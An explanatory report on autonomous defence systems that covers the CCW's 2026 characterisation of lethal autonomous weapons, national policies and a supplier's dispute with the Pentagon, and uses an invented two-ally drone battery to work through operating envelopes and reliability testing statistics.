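# Autonomous Defence Systems Between States: Reliability, Changing Conditions and Verification

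## What autonomous defence systems are and how their faults cross borders

An autonomous defence system is a military system that can identify, select and engage a target without a person carrying out those steps. Engaging a target means using force against it, usually by firing at it or flying into it. Such systems predate the current debate about artificial intelligence. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles close to a ship, entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. According to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), during an engagement Phalanx searches, detects, evaluates threats, tracks, fires, and assesses whether it has destroyed the target, all with no operator input.

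Phalanx mostly faces missiles and military aircraft in places with few civilians. Sari expects that to change, because machine learning lets a system recognise targets in busier surroundings, and armed forces will probably use it on more kinds of target in more kinds of place. States also sell these systems to one another, run them jointly and station them along borders, so an error in a system that one state built can kill another state's citizens or look like an attack to a third state.

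The numbers from here on come from an invented case. Two allies, State A and State B, run a battery that shoots down drones. State A built it and State B hosts it, 12 kilometres from the border with a hostile state. Its radar detects small drones up to 20 kilometres away, so it covers up to 8 kilometres of the hostile state's airspace. A drone flying at 50 metres a second reaches the battery four minutes after crossing the border.

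### From sensor to weapon

An autonomous defence system works in four stages. A sensor, such as a radar, camera or heat detector, measures something. A classifier, the part of the software that sorts objects into kinds, labels the object, for example as "attack drone" or "bird". An engagement rule determines whether the system may fire at an object with that label, in that place and at that moment. If the rule allows it, the weapon fires, and it may miss. The classifier and the engagement rule fail in different ways. If a battery mistakes an ambulance helicopter for a drone, the classifier is at fault. If it correctly identifies a hostile drone but fires while the drone is still over a village in a neighbouring state, the rule is at fault.

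In older systems, engineers write the classifier by hand. For the invented battery, they might label as hostile anything that flies below 300 metres, moves at between 30 and 80 metres a second and gives no reply to a radio identity check. Anyone can read these rules and see in advance that they would misclassify an ambulance helicopter with a broken transponder, flying low at 60 metres a second. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a study by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, says that older air defences have fixed and fairly simple target profiles, so an operator is more likely to understand what might set them off.

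Engineers build a machine-learned classifier from examples. They collect, say, 50,000 radar tracks that people have already labelled, and an algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers until the output agrees with most of the labels. The finished classifier gives each new object a score between 0 and 1, and the engineers choose a threshold, perhaps 0.9, above which the battery treats the object as hostile. This method can pick up patterns that nobody could have written down. But the classifier contains no written rule for recognising an ambulance helicopter, and if a new crop-spraying drone scores 0.97, the engineers may be unable to explain why. As the Turkish broadcaster A News points out, some autonomous weapons use no AI at all. A learned classifier can also be part of a weapon that a person fires.

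A strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 shows why it helps to keep the stages apart. According to a New York Times investigation, relayed in Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, Russian operators launched about six drones towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front, with no radio link back. One drone's software selected a target, most likely the propane tanks that its makers had trained it to recognise. The drone missed, struck the wall of an apartment building and killed three people. If that account is right, the classifier probably worked as its makers intended and the weapon missed at the last stage. Whether anyone should have sent such a drone to a petrol station beside people's homes is a separate, legal question.

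### Kinds of system and the people who run them

Phalanx, the Dutch Goalkeeper and Germany's MANTIS belong to the oldest family, ship and air defence. MANTIS shoots down rockets and mortar rounds over land. Interceptor drones do similar work more cheaply by flying at the attacker. Poland and Romania adopted one, the American Merops, in late 2025 against Russian drones. It can steer by onboard AI when jamming cuts its links. Loitering munitions circle over an area until a target appears. Israel's Harpy, for example, circles until an enemy radar transmits, then dives on the signal.

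The most common autonomous weapons in Ukraine are now drones that guide themselves only at the end of a flight. An operator finds and designates a target, and software steers for the final seconds, holding the lock even if jamming breaks the radio link. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy. Ukraine's TFL-1, an add-on module for small attack drones, works this way. According to Hindustan Times, Ukraine's defence ministry ran tests in September 2026 in which each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. The ministry says a human still decides to use the technology.

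The human role during an attack also varies. Under human approval, the system fires only after a person agrees to that particular shot. Under human supervision, it fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With no human role, it completes the attack and nobody can step in, as over Zaporizhzhia. Military writers describe these arrangements as having a human in, on or out of the loop, respectively. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) cautions that these are not agreed legal categories, and that much depends on whether an operator can actually intervene before an engagement.

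When time is short, crews tend to supervise the system instead of approving each shot. If twenty drones cross the border together, an operator at the invented battery who approves each shot in turn has an average of 12 seconds per drone before the first wave arrives. Warship crews have even less time against fast missiles. According to Știrile ProTV's *„Roboții ucigași” și dilema etică a războiului modern*, Laurent Gisel of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said that these crews supervise the defence without approving each interception, and that the risk to civilians at sea is limited. That limited risk would not justify the same practice for a battery on land firing over a town.

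### What counts as a lethal autonomous weapons system

Diplomats call these weapons lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) and discuss them in Geneva under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026 the convention's group of governmental experts adopted a report that characterises LAWS in paragraph 25. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post by Aurel Sari on EJIL: Talk!, gives the wording. A LAWS is "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that, with no operator stepping in, can identify, select and engage a target and cause loss of life by doing so.

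The definition depends mostly on the word "capable". Before the group adopted it, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said that "is capable of" governs everything after it, including the manner of engagement, according to a United Nations transcript of the session. On this reading, it doesn't matter what the weapon was designed for or what its primary function is. The group had considered proposals to use such criteria but didn't adopt them. Phalanx therefore seems to remain a LAWS even when its crew sets it to wait for their approval, since it still has the capability.

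The clause about loss of life covers more weapons than it may first appear to. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, object that many weapons built only to destroy equipment can also kill, for instance when debris falls on an inhabited area. On that reading, the invented battery is a LAWS even though it shoots only at uncrewed targets. The phrase "operating together" also widens the class. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which, Sari argues, would have left out a weather station that only sends data to a missile battery. In den Bosch maintained that the new phrase means the same as the old one, but Sari doubts it. If the new phrase is broader and State A sends the battery data from a distant radar, that radar might now need a legal review to check that it can be used lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva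 Conventions requires parties to the protocol to review new weapons in this way.

Several delegations asked what "specific group of targets" meant in paragraph 25. The chair answered that the people who plan, decide on or carry out the attack must have determined the group themselves, for example by identifying a particular enemy formation. If they specify only a category, such as "armoured vehicles", and the system determines which objects to attack, the system still falls within the characterisation.

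Phalanx and similar systems, the Harpy, and the Zaporizhzhia drone all meet this test, because people gave each of them a category of target (incoming missile, active radar, propane tank) and left it to find a specific target of that kind. Software that only advises does not meet the test. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a page by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), gives the example of a vision system that draws an operator's attention to objects but cannot respond to them.

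Other cases are open to dispute:

- CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes an American missile that was to carry six submunitions up to 190 miles and release them over a group of vehicles that people had selected, after which each would find its own victim. The commanders chose the group, which suggests that the weapon is outside. Yet each submunition could search for armoured vehicles unaided, and capability is supposed to be what counts.
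- A last-mile drone is outside while a person designates the target. A software change could let the same camera and processor do the choosing.
- Lundgren and Wood count landmines as autonomous under the broad definitions that most governments and campaigners use. It is doubtful, though, whether a pressure plate "identifies" or "selects" anything.

Lundgren and Wood also object that a definition based on what a system *can* do, read strictly, excludes a system that has broken down, which is just when regulators would want it covered. They would add the words "if properly functioning". They are criticising the American definition, but the experts' phrase "capable of" seems open to the same objection.

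Meeting the characterisation does not make a system illegal. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript, Switzerland's delegate described a two-tier approach that would prohibit certain systems and regulate others. Paragraph 25 is also not binding. A review conference in November 2026 gave the experts two more years but left the legal form of any instrument undecided.

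### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to these weapons as it does to any other. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives, and it protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Attackers must also take precautions, including doing everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, told WGCU (*U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*, 2026) that machines may miss contextual signals that a soldier wants to surrender. Lawyers disagree about when verification must happen. The ICRC, as Sari reads it, wants verification complete before anyone activates the weapon. Sari argues that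 the duty applies to the particular object under attack, so it cannot be fully met until a person or machine has found that object. If Sari is right, proportionality cannot be assessed until then either, because the assessment requires a known military target.

### Words for failure

Reliability is the probability that a system does what its users require of it under stated conditions. A car that starts on 99 of 100 mornings above freezing is 99 per cent reliable in those conditions, but nobody can work out from that figure how it will start at minus twenty. Predictability is how well the people responsible can foresee what a system will do and with what effects. A bus that always comes ten minutes late is predictable but unreliable by its timetable. A weapon that is reliable but unpredictable is more dangerous than one that is predictable but unreliable. The invented battery might bring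 down 95 of 100 test drones while its crew has no idea which five will get through or what else it might fire at. The experts' text once required systems to operate "predictably" and "reliably", but the American and Russian delegations had both words removed, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* (2026), which cites the Washington Post.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was built and tested on and what it meets in use. A shop that forecasts its December ice-cream sales from July's receipts has this problem. Brittleness is a sharp loss of performance after a change that a person would cope with, as when a phone won't unlock because its owner has put on sunglasses. A battery trained on summer skies faces a distribution shift when geese arrive in autumn, but it is brittle only if its performance then drops sharply. Civilian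 components are a further concern. Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?* warned that military use demands far more robustness, and more resistance to interference, than civilian designs generally have. Two of the Zaporizhzhia drones contained a minicomputer that is sold to students and costs from $249.

People in this field often confuse two senses of "verification". Behaviour verification means showing by test, analysis or proof that a system acts as specified. Treaty verification means checking that another state is keeping an agreement, which requires access that the other state may have reasons to refuse.

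### Four ways a fault crosses a border

Faults cross borders most directly when allies share a system. Suppose State A sends a shared battery a software update that makes it worse at telling geese from drones. State B's soldiers are stationed beside the battery, and State B's villages lie beneath the targets it fires at. The two governments have to agree on who may see the test results, change the software and order the battery to stop firing, although each answers for its own forces under its own law.

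A seller and a buyer have less in common. If State A also sells the battery to a desert country, the seller knows how it performed in tests, while the buyer knows the local dust and air traffic. The buyer must judge the battery even though the seller has commercial and military reasons to keep its workings secret, and the seller may lose track of where it goes next. Türkiye told the Geneva experts that nothing in their report should require states to share source code or training data. Armenia regretted that the draft left out the risks of transfer and diversion.

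A neighbour, or any third state, may be at risk from an autonomous defence system even if it has signed no agreement about it. An interceptor that misses near the border may land on the other side, and a passing airliner put at risk may belong to a country with no part in the dispute. The people at risk have no say in how the battery is set up, and their government may not know that the battery exists.

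The hostile state's forces will try to deceive the battery's classifier, and they will also have to interpret what the battery does. If it shoots down a police drone on their side of the border, their commander has minutes to judge whether it malfunctioned or an attack has begun. The two governments need a way to tell a malfunction from an attack, and perhaps to check that both are keeping to limits on such systems, without showing each other how to defeat them.

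## Stating what a system may do and which national rules apply

Before anyone can test an autonomous defence system, someone has to write down what it may do. This document, the operating envelope, lists the targets, places, times, weather and number of engagements for which a state approves the system. The crew needs it to know when to switch the system off, and testers need it to know what counts as a mistake.

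### An envelope for the invented battery

States A and B share a hypothetical battery, and all its numbers are invented. It defends a strip of State B's land. At the edge of its radar's range, a small drone appears only as a moving dot. The battery can classify an object only within 5 kilometres, where its camera can make out a shape. It tracks about 10,000 objects a year at that range, and 10 of them are hostile. The others include birds, light aircraft and farmers' drones. The battery may not fire across the border, which is 12 kilometres away.

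A drone flying at 50 metres a second covers the last 5 kilometres in 100 seconds. If twenty arrive together, an operator who waits for the camera before approving each shot has 5 seconds per drone, instead of the 12 that the radar alone would allow. The allies therefore want the battery to fire by itself while a person watches, so the envelope must specify in advance much of what an operator would otherwise decide shot by shot.

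| Item | Vague wording | Wording that a tester can use |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Hostile drones | Uncrewed aircraft with a wingspan of 1 to 3 metres, flying towards the defended strip below 300 metres at 30 to 80 metres a second, with no reply to the radio identity check. Never a crewed aircraft or anything on the ground |
| Area | Near the border | Launch only at targets within 5 kilometres of the battery. No interceptor may fly more than 10 kilometres from it |
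| Duration | In periods of threat | Up to 12 hours, after which an officer must switch the battery on again |
| Weather | Suitable weather | Visibility of at least 5 kilometres, wind below 15 metres a second, no rain or snow |
| Engagements | As needed | Six interceptors, after which the battery waits for an officer's permission |
| Shut-off | Operators can intervene | Either ally's duty officer can stop launches within 2 seconds and destroy interceptors in flight. If the battery loses contact with both officers for 10 seconds, it stops firing |

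Setting these limits takes some arithmetic, as the line on area shows. Suppose an interceptor flies at 80 metres a second for up to three minutes. It can travel 14.4 kilometres, which is far enough to chase a retreating drone over the border, even if the battery launched it lawfully. The interceptor must therefore destroy itself 10 kilometres out. Because the enemy may jam satellite navigation, it also needs a timer that destroys it after 120 seconds. In still air it will have flown at most 9.6 kilometres. If the crew ignored the wind limit and launched it with a tailwind of 15 metres a second, it could fly 11.4 kilometres, beyond the 10-kilometre limit.

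A raid of twenty drones would use up the cap of six interceptors, and an officer would have to extend it in the middle of the attack. But the cap limits the damage from an unforeseen fault, such as a software update that makes the battery fire at every light aircraft.

### How a vague envelope spoils the tests

Suppose the allies had accepted the vague wording. They launch 100 test drones, 80 in clear weather and 20 in rain, and the battery brings down 78 of the 80 and 8 of the 20. State A, which built the battery, says rain is not suitable weather and reports a success rate of 97.5 per cent. State B counts every flight and reports 86 per cent. Both calculations are correct, and more test drones would not settle the disagreement. State A could blame any failure on unsuitable conditions, so no result could show that the battery fell short.

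The count of wrongful shots has the same problem. If the battery shoots down a farmer's stray survey drone, one officer may record a success against an unidentified aircraft and another a false alarm. With 9,990 harmless objects a year and only 10 hostile ones, that choice could change the battery's record more than any improvement by its engineers. Even the precise wording is not enough here, because a camera cannot measure hostile intent and a stray survey drone might match every feature on the list. The allies should add that shooting down a harmless drone counts as an error even when it fits the description.

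A precise envelope can still leave out conditions that matter. A builder who knows that the camera fails in fog has a reason to exclude fog. The battery will then pass its tests but will not operate on foggy mornings, when an attacker might choose to strike. Because the exclusion is stated, State B can at least see the gap and post soldiers to cover it.

### What American policy requires

The United States has one of the most detailed public policies on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that the directive covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further human intervention. Unlike the Geneva characterisation, this definition has no clause about loss of life, so it can cover an anti-drone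 battery without proof that falling debris could kill someone. The directive does not cover mines.

Every weapon's design must allow its commander and crew to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government has kept "appropriate" flexible, explaining in a 2018 paper that the right level can vary between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. Human judgement does not require control of each shot, so an American commander who understood the battery's limits and decided when and where to switch it on might already have exercised enough judgement.

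The testing rules are more concrete. Testers must check that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. It must complete its engagements within the time, area and other constraints its commander intended, and if it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for input. In effect, this requires an operating envelope. Any change to how the system operates, including through machine learning, requires new testing. If State A followed this rule, it could not retrain the battery's classifier on autumn geese and rely on the summer's results.

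Senior officials must also approve the systems that the directive covers, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The deputy secretary can waive review for "urgent military need", and the defence act for 2026 requires the department to tell Congress of any waiver.

The 2023 text exempts some weapons from this senior review, including operator-supervised systems that engage equipment to defend a staffed installation against sudden or massed attack. Under such a rule, the invented battery would probably be exempt if it guarded a barracks with a crew supervising it. The exemption might not apply if the battery guarded open countryside, and would not apply if nobody supervised it. Without the exemption, the battery could need two rounds of approval.

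The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, though even officers have got this wrong. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office who wrongly said in 2021 that policy required a person to authorise each engagement at some point. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the revised directive showed the department was serious about having a process, but called it an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks.

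### The missing revision and the new doctrine

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security which, according to DefenseScoop (2026), reversed several of the previous administration's oversight requirements. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update Directive 3000.09. Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, relaying the Washington Post, reported that the new text was still not public at the end of September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have released it by early December. It may have finished the update in private. The law requires it to notify the defence committees of Congress within 30 days of a change, but does not require it to notify allies.

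The revision's changes are therefore unknown, though the memorandum gives some hints. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), it calls for yearly reviews of the directive, for autonomous weapons that respect the chain of command, and for contracts that stop suppliers from disabling critical systems without federal approval. Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he feared the department would move too fast. Michael Horowitz, who had the job of updating the directive in 2022, was less concerned because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. He still wanted Congress to put the human role in law. A department official told NOTUS that a human operator had always been in the loop under the directive, which repeats the colonel's mistake.

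The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine, the manual that staffs follow when they choose what to strike, and approved the new text in April 2026 without announcing it. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the doctrine describes current practice as a human initiating actions and foresees systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that the speed of future war might require "completely autonomous systems". It warns against relying on AI output without human oversight and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but supplies none. The doctrine matters because it teaches planners what to expect. It does not approve any particular weapon, so a system of the kind it describes would still have to satisfy Directive 3000.09.

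The Pentagon is also trying to buy and field such systems faster. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, which has not yet been created. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that planners aim to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and reach an initial capability by 1 October. Vincent writes that a new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says instead that the president can create the command and notify Congress afterwards, though its special budget and buying powers may need legislation. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, describes a memo meant to reform the Pentagon's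 long approval processes for counter-drone weapons like the battery.

### China, the United Kingdom and France

China defines lethal autonomous weapons much more narrowly. Its 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks listed their features, including that nobody can stop them once they have started and that they can learn by themselves beyond what people expect. A battery with an off switch would fall outside this definition. In 2022 China divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones and acceptable ones that stay under human control. It seems to have published no counterpart to Directive 3000.09, so outsiders cannot tell how its forces apply the distinction.

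*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy statement, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can provide that involvement by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its operating limits beforehand, so on the British view tight limits can partly replace real-time supervision.

In France, the Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the armed forces minister, recommended in 2021 that the country renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons but accept lethal weapons with some autonomous functions. The committee distinguishes the two roughly by whether the weapon can change its own rules of operation beyond the limits that commanders set. The invented battery, with its fixed software, would be acceptable under this test, but a version that kept learning from each engagement might not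 be.

These statements are several years old, and internal rules may have changed since. Under the statements as written, none of the four governments would clearly forbid the battery while a crew watches it. They would disagree if the crew left or if the software began to change itself.

### How one battery can be legal for one ally only

Suppose State A's rules copy the American directive, while State B's law requires a person to approve every engagement. Twenty drones approach. State A's officer can leave the battery in supervised mode because the officer has set the envelope, watches the screen and can stop the firing. State B's officer must approve each shot within 5 seconds or let the drone through. When State B's officer takes over the shift from State A's, the same battery running the same code goes from permitted to restricted.

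Allies disagree on this point. Varella (2026) reports in *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* that the American delegation in Geneva refused the term "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, which many other delegations thought too weak.

For each limit in the envelope, States A and B could adopt whichever nation's rule is stricter. Both could then run the battery at any hour, but it would cope badly with a large raid. They could instead keep two settings, one for each nation's officers, and accept the risk that a tired crew leaves the wrong one on. The stricter envelope seems safer in peacetime, when a wrongful shot is the more likely disaster. In an open war, the allies might reasonably choose to keep two settings.

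Either way, each ally has to know what the other's government approved, which can be hard to find out. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that Pentagon officials would not discuss which weapons had gone through the senior review. A partner in State B's position might never learn whether the reviewers had examined the battery, exempted it or waived the review.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also limit what a system may do, and in 2026 such a limit led to a court case. Anthropic makes Claude, a general-purpose AI model that the US military began using in 2024. The company's terms barred its use for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that quotes the appeal judgment closely, describes the dispute. In January Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use"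 language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and it refused on the 26th. In early March he formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

Anthropic's main argument was about reliability. Varella reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons and that the necessary oversight did not yet exist. In court, the company also said that the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety and that it could not turn Claude off remotely.

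The Pentagon's case was about control. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes a post by Todd Blanche of the Justice Department, who wrote that operational control belongs to the military, "not a tech company". Officials also feared that Claude might stop working at a bad moment. They pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding.

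According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the barred purposes, so it would seem to lose little by agreeing to the bans. The best explanation for its refusal is that a ban needs interpreting, and the military did not want to argue with a supplier over borderline cases during an operation. Human Rights Watch, in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), took the refusal as a clear sign that the Pentagon would not uphold meaningful safeguards on weapons. The refusal alone doesn't prove that, because the government could want sole authority over the limits and still set strict ones. Nobody outside the government can check whether it has set strict limits, because the revised directive is unpublished.

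Hegseth had acted under two laws, and the courts split. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) set aside one designation. It found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and had no articulable reason to expect sabotage. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the law covers a supplier who openly restricts a product, whatever the motive. The lack of a remote switch did not decide the case, because new versions of Claude would carry whatever restrictions Anthropic trained into them. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant the law to cover sabotage, not honest restrictions.

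Neither ruling decided whether AI is reliable enough to run a weapon. Anthropic worried about a system that attacks when it shouldn't. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the appeals court accepted the department's worry about a defence system that might "fail to engage". Either would be a failure of the invented battery, so its envelope would have to cover both.

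OpenAI, a rival company, reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the February break. The reported wording, which Varella quotes, bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This may restrict very little, because Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgement rather than control, and the department can rewrite its own policy.

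On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later the court had not decided, and Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), thought a rehearing was likely.

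The surviving designation stands until Anthropic wins, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that federal contractors who rely on Anthropic's models face legal risk and disruption. An ally could also be affected. If State A issued such an order and the battery's software depended on the excluded model, the manufacturer would have to replace it. State B would then have a changed weapon on its soil that the old test results no longer described.

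## Measuring reliability before deployment

Once States A and B have a precise operating envelope, they can count the battery's failures inside it. The battery can fail by letting a hostile drone through or by treating a harmless object as hostile. Each kind of failure needs its own trials, and the allies need more trials to claim a lower failure rate.

### How many trials support a claim

Let p be the probability that the battery treats a harmless object as hostile. It gets one harmless object right with probability 1 − p and, if the trials are independent, n in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.1 per cent, the battery has a 90 per cent chance of completing 100 trials without an error, so State B learns very little from a clean run of 100. The chance falls to 37 per cent for 1,000 trials and to just under 5 per cent for 2,995.

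If State B accepts only batteries that come through 2,995 trials cleanly, it will accept one with an error rate of 0.1 per cent or worse at most one time in twenty. Statisticians call this 95 per cent confidence. It does not mean that an accepted battery has a 95 per cent chance of being good, because that also depends on how many bad batteries State B is offered. To find the number of clean trials for any other rate, set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solve for n:

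n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system's failure rate is below 0.01 per cent takes 29,956 tests without a failure. Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives nearly the same answer, 30,000. For a rate below 0.1 per cent, the documentation of reliability, a software package for engineers, gives 2,995 tests. Jose (2023) uses the exact formula to show that 59 samples without a failure support a claim of 95 per cent reliability.

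Allowing one error makes the test much longer. State B would then need 4,742 trials to support the 0.1 per cent claim and 47,437 to support the 0.01 per cent claim. Before testing starts, it also has to decide how many errors to allow. Suppose it plans 2,995 trials with no errors allowed, sees one error and then extends the test to 4,742. A battery with an error rate of exactly 0.1 per cent would have two chances to pass, and would pass 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5.

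State A also has a fair complaint about this test. A battery with a true error rate of 0.05 per cent, half the contract limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 2,995 trials without an error. To pass reliably, a battery must have an error rate far below the limit.

Some engineers start from prior beliefs about the software and update them as results arrive, which can make a failure an even bigger setback. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), a cautious assessor who has reached 95 per cent confidence may lose it after one failure and, under one of four sets of assumptions, never regain it, however many clean trials follow. Two allies with different starting assumptions could therefore disagree after the same failure about whether further trials could ever restore confidence in the battery.

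Militaries often accept weaker evidence. STAT T&E COE (2013), a Pentagon centre for test statistics, describes a "three times rule" for showing how long equipment runs between failures. A drone that should run for 100 hours between failures flies for 300 hours and passes if it fails no more than once. A drone that averages only 100 hours will still pass about 20 per cent of the time, so the rule gives 80 per cent confidence instead of 95. That may be enough for a motor, which the owner can replace when it wears out, but it is weak evidence that a weapon will not fire at a light aircraft.

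Testing for missed drones, the other kind of failure, costs more because testers have to launch each target. If the system stops 95 of 100 test drones, State A may advertise a 95 per cent success rate, but at the usual 95 per cent confidence level the result shows only that the true rate is at least about 90 per cent.

### Why half the alarms can be wrong

Whether a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent is low enough depends on the base rate, the share of observed objects that are hostile. The battery classifies 10,000 objects a year, of which 10 are hostile. If it catches 95 per cent of the hostile ones at that false alarm rate, it flags about 9.5 hostile drones a year and about 10 of the 9,990 harmless objects, so roughly half of its alarms are wrong.

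| False alarm rate | Harmless objects flagged in a year | Share of alarms that are right | Clean trials needed to show a lower rate | Time for those objects to fly past one battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 9% | 299 | 11 days |
| 0.1% | 10 | 49% | 2,995 | 3.6 months |
| 0.01% | 1 | 90% | 29,956 | 3 years |

The last two columns apply if the allies run the battery with its launcher disabled and record what it would have fired at. They can do this without buying test targets, because birds and farmers' drones already fly past. But to confirm a false-alarm rate low enough for 90 per cent of alarms to be right, they would need three years of ordinary traffic. They could not change the software in that time, because a new version would need new trials.

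Evidence about crewed aircraft is harder to collect. Suppose 500 of each year's objects are light aircraft and helicopters. Collecting 2,995 of them would take six years, so the allies would have the least evidence about the errors that matter most. They could hire pilots to fly past, or replay recorded flights, but 500 recordings of the same helicopter on the same route are not 500 independent trials. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, a 2022 paper, works out what can be concluded from such trials when one result may depend on the last.

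The base rate also changes with the political situation, even if the software stays the same. If the hostile state launched 1,000 drones in a year of open war and harmless traffic did not change, the battery would flag about 950 of them along with the same 10 harmless objects, and 99 per cent of its alarms would be right. A crew that learned to trust the battery in wartime would trust it too much a month after the ceasefire. The American Patriot crews who shot down two friendly aircraft over Iraq in 2003 also faced far more friendly aircraft than hostile missiles.

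### When a whole fleet has the same fault

Suppose now that several allies buy 100 batteries between them, and that each battery has a 1 per cent chance of containing a serious fault of its own, such as a badly soldered radar cable. On average, one battery will be faulty. The chance of at least one faulty battery is 63 per cent, but the chance of more than five is about 1 in 2,000.

Suppose instead that the batteries share one piece of software with a 1 per cent chance of containing a serious fault. The average number of faulty batteries is still one, but there is now a 99 per cent chance that no battery has the fault and a 1 per cent chance that all 100 do. An enemy who finds the fault can use it against every ally at once.

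Buying more batteries of the same design protects against a fault in one unit, such as a badly soldered cable, but not against a flaw in the software they all run. Suppose two batteries cover the same village and each misses 5 per cent of drones. If their misses are independent, both miss the same drone 0.25 per cent of the time. If they run the same classifier and see the drone from similar angles, the figure could be close to 5 per cent. An ally that wants an effective backup needs one of a different design, such as a gun controlled by hand-written rules, and must pay to train crews on both.

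However, allies that share software can test it much faster by pooling their records. A hundred batteries with traffic like the invented one's would together see almost a million harmless objects a year, enough to reach 29,956 in 11 days. Faults that one ally would need years to notice could appear within two weeks. This works only if the allies record errors in the same way and actually share the records, and if one country's birds and aircraft resemble another's.

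The allies would also be wise not to switch on all 100 at once. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, a 2014 paper, describes how to build confidence in stages, using airliners as its example. Flight tests cannot show that an aircraft type will fly its whole working life without a software failure, but they may give enough confidence to fly a small fleet for six months. That experience then supports a larger fleet for the next six. A counter-drone fleet could grow in the same way, though unlike an airliner fleet it would face an enemy looking for faults while the evidence builds up.

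### What published trials have found

Published trials of military systems rarely come near these numbers. In July 2025 the US Navy tested drone boats off California. According to Reuters, one boat stalled, and a second hit it and vaulted over its deck while officials were trying to fix a software glitch. Weeks earlier, another drone boat had suddenly accelerated while under tow and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from a mix of software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Pentagon then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of those suppliers, which says it stands behind its product.

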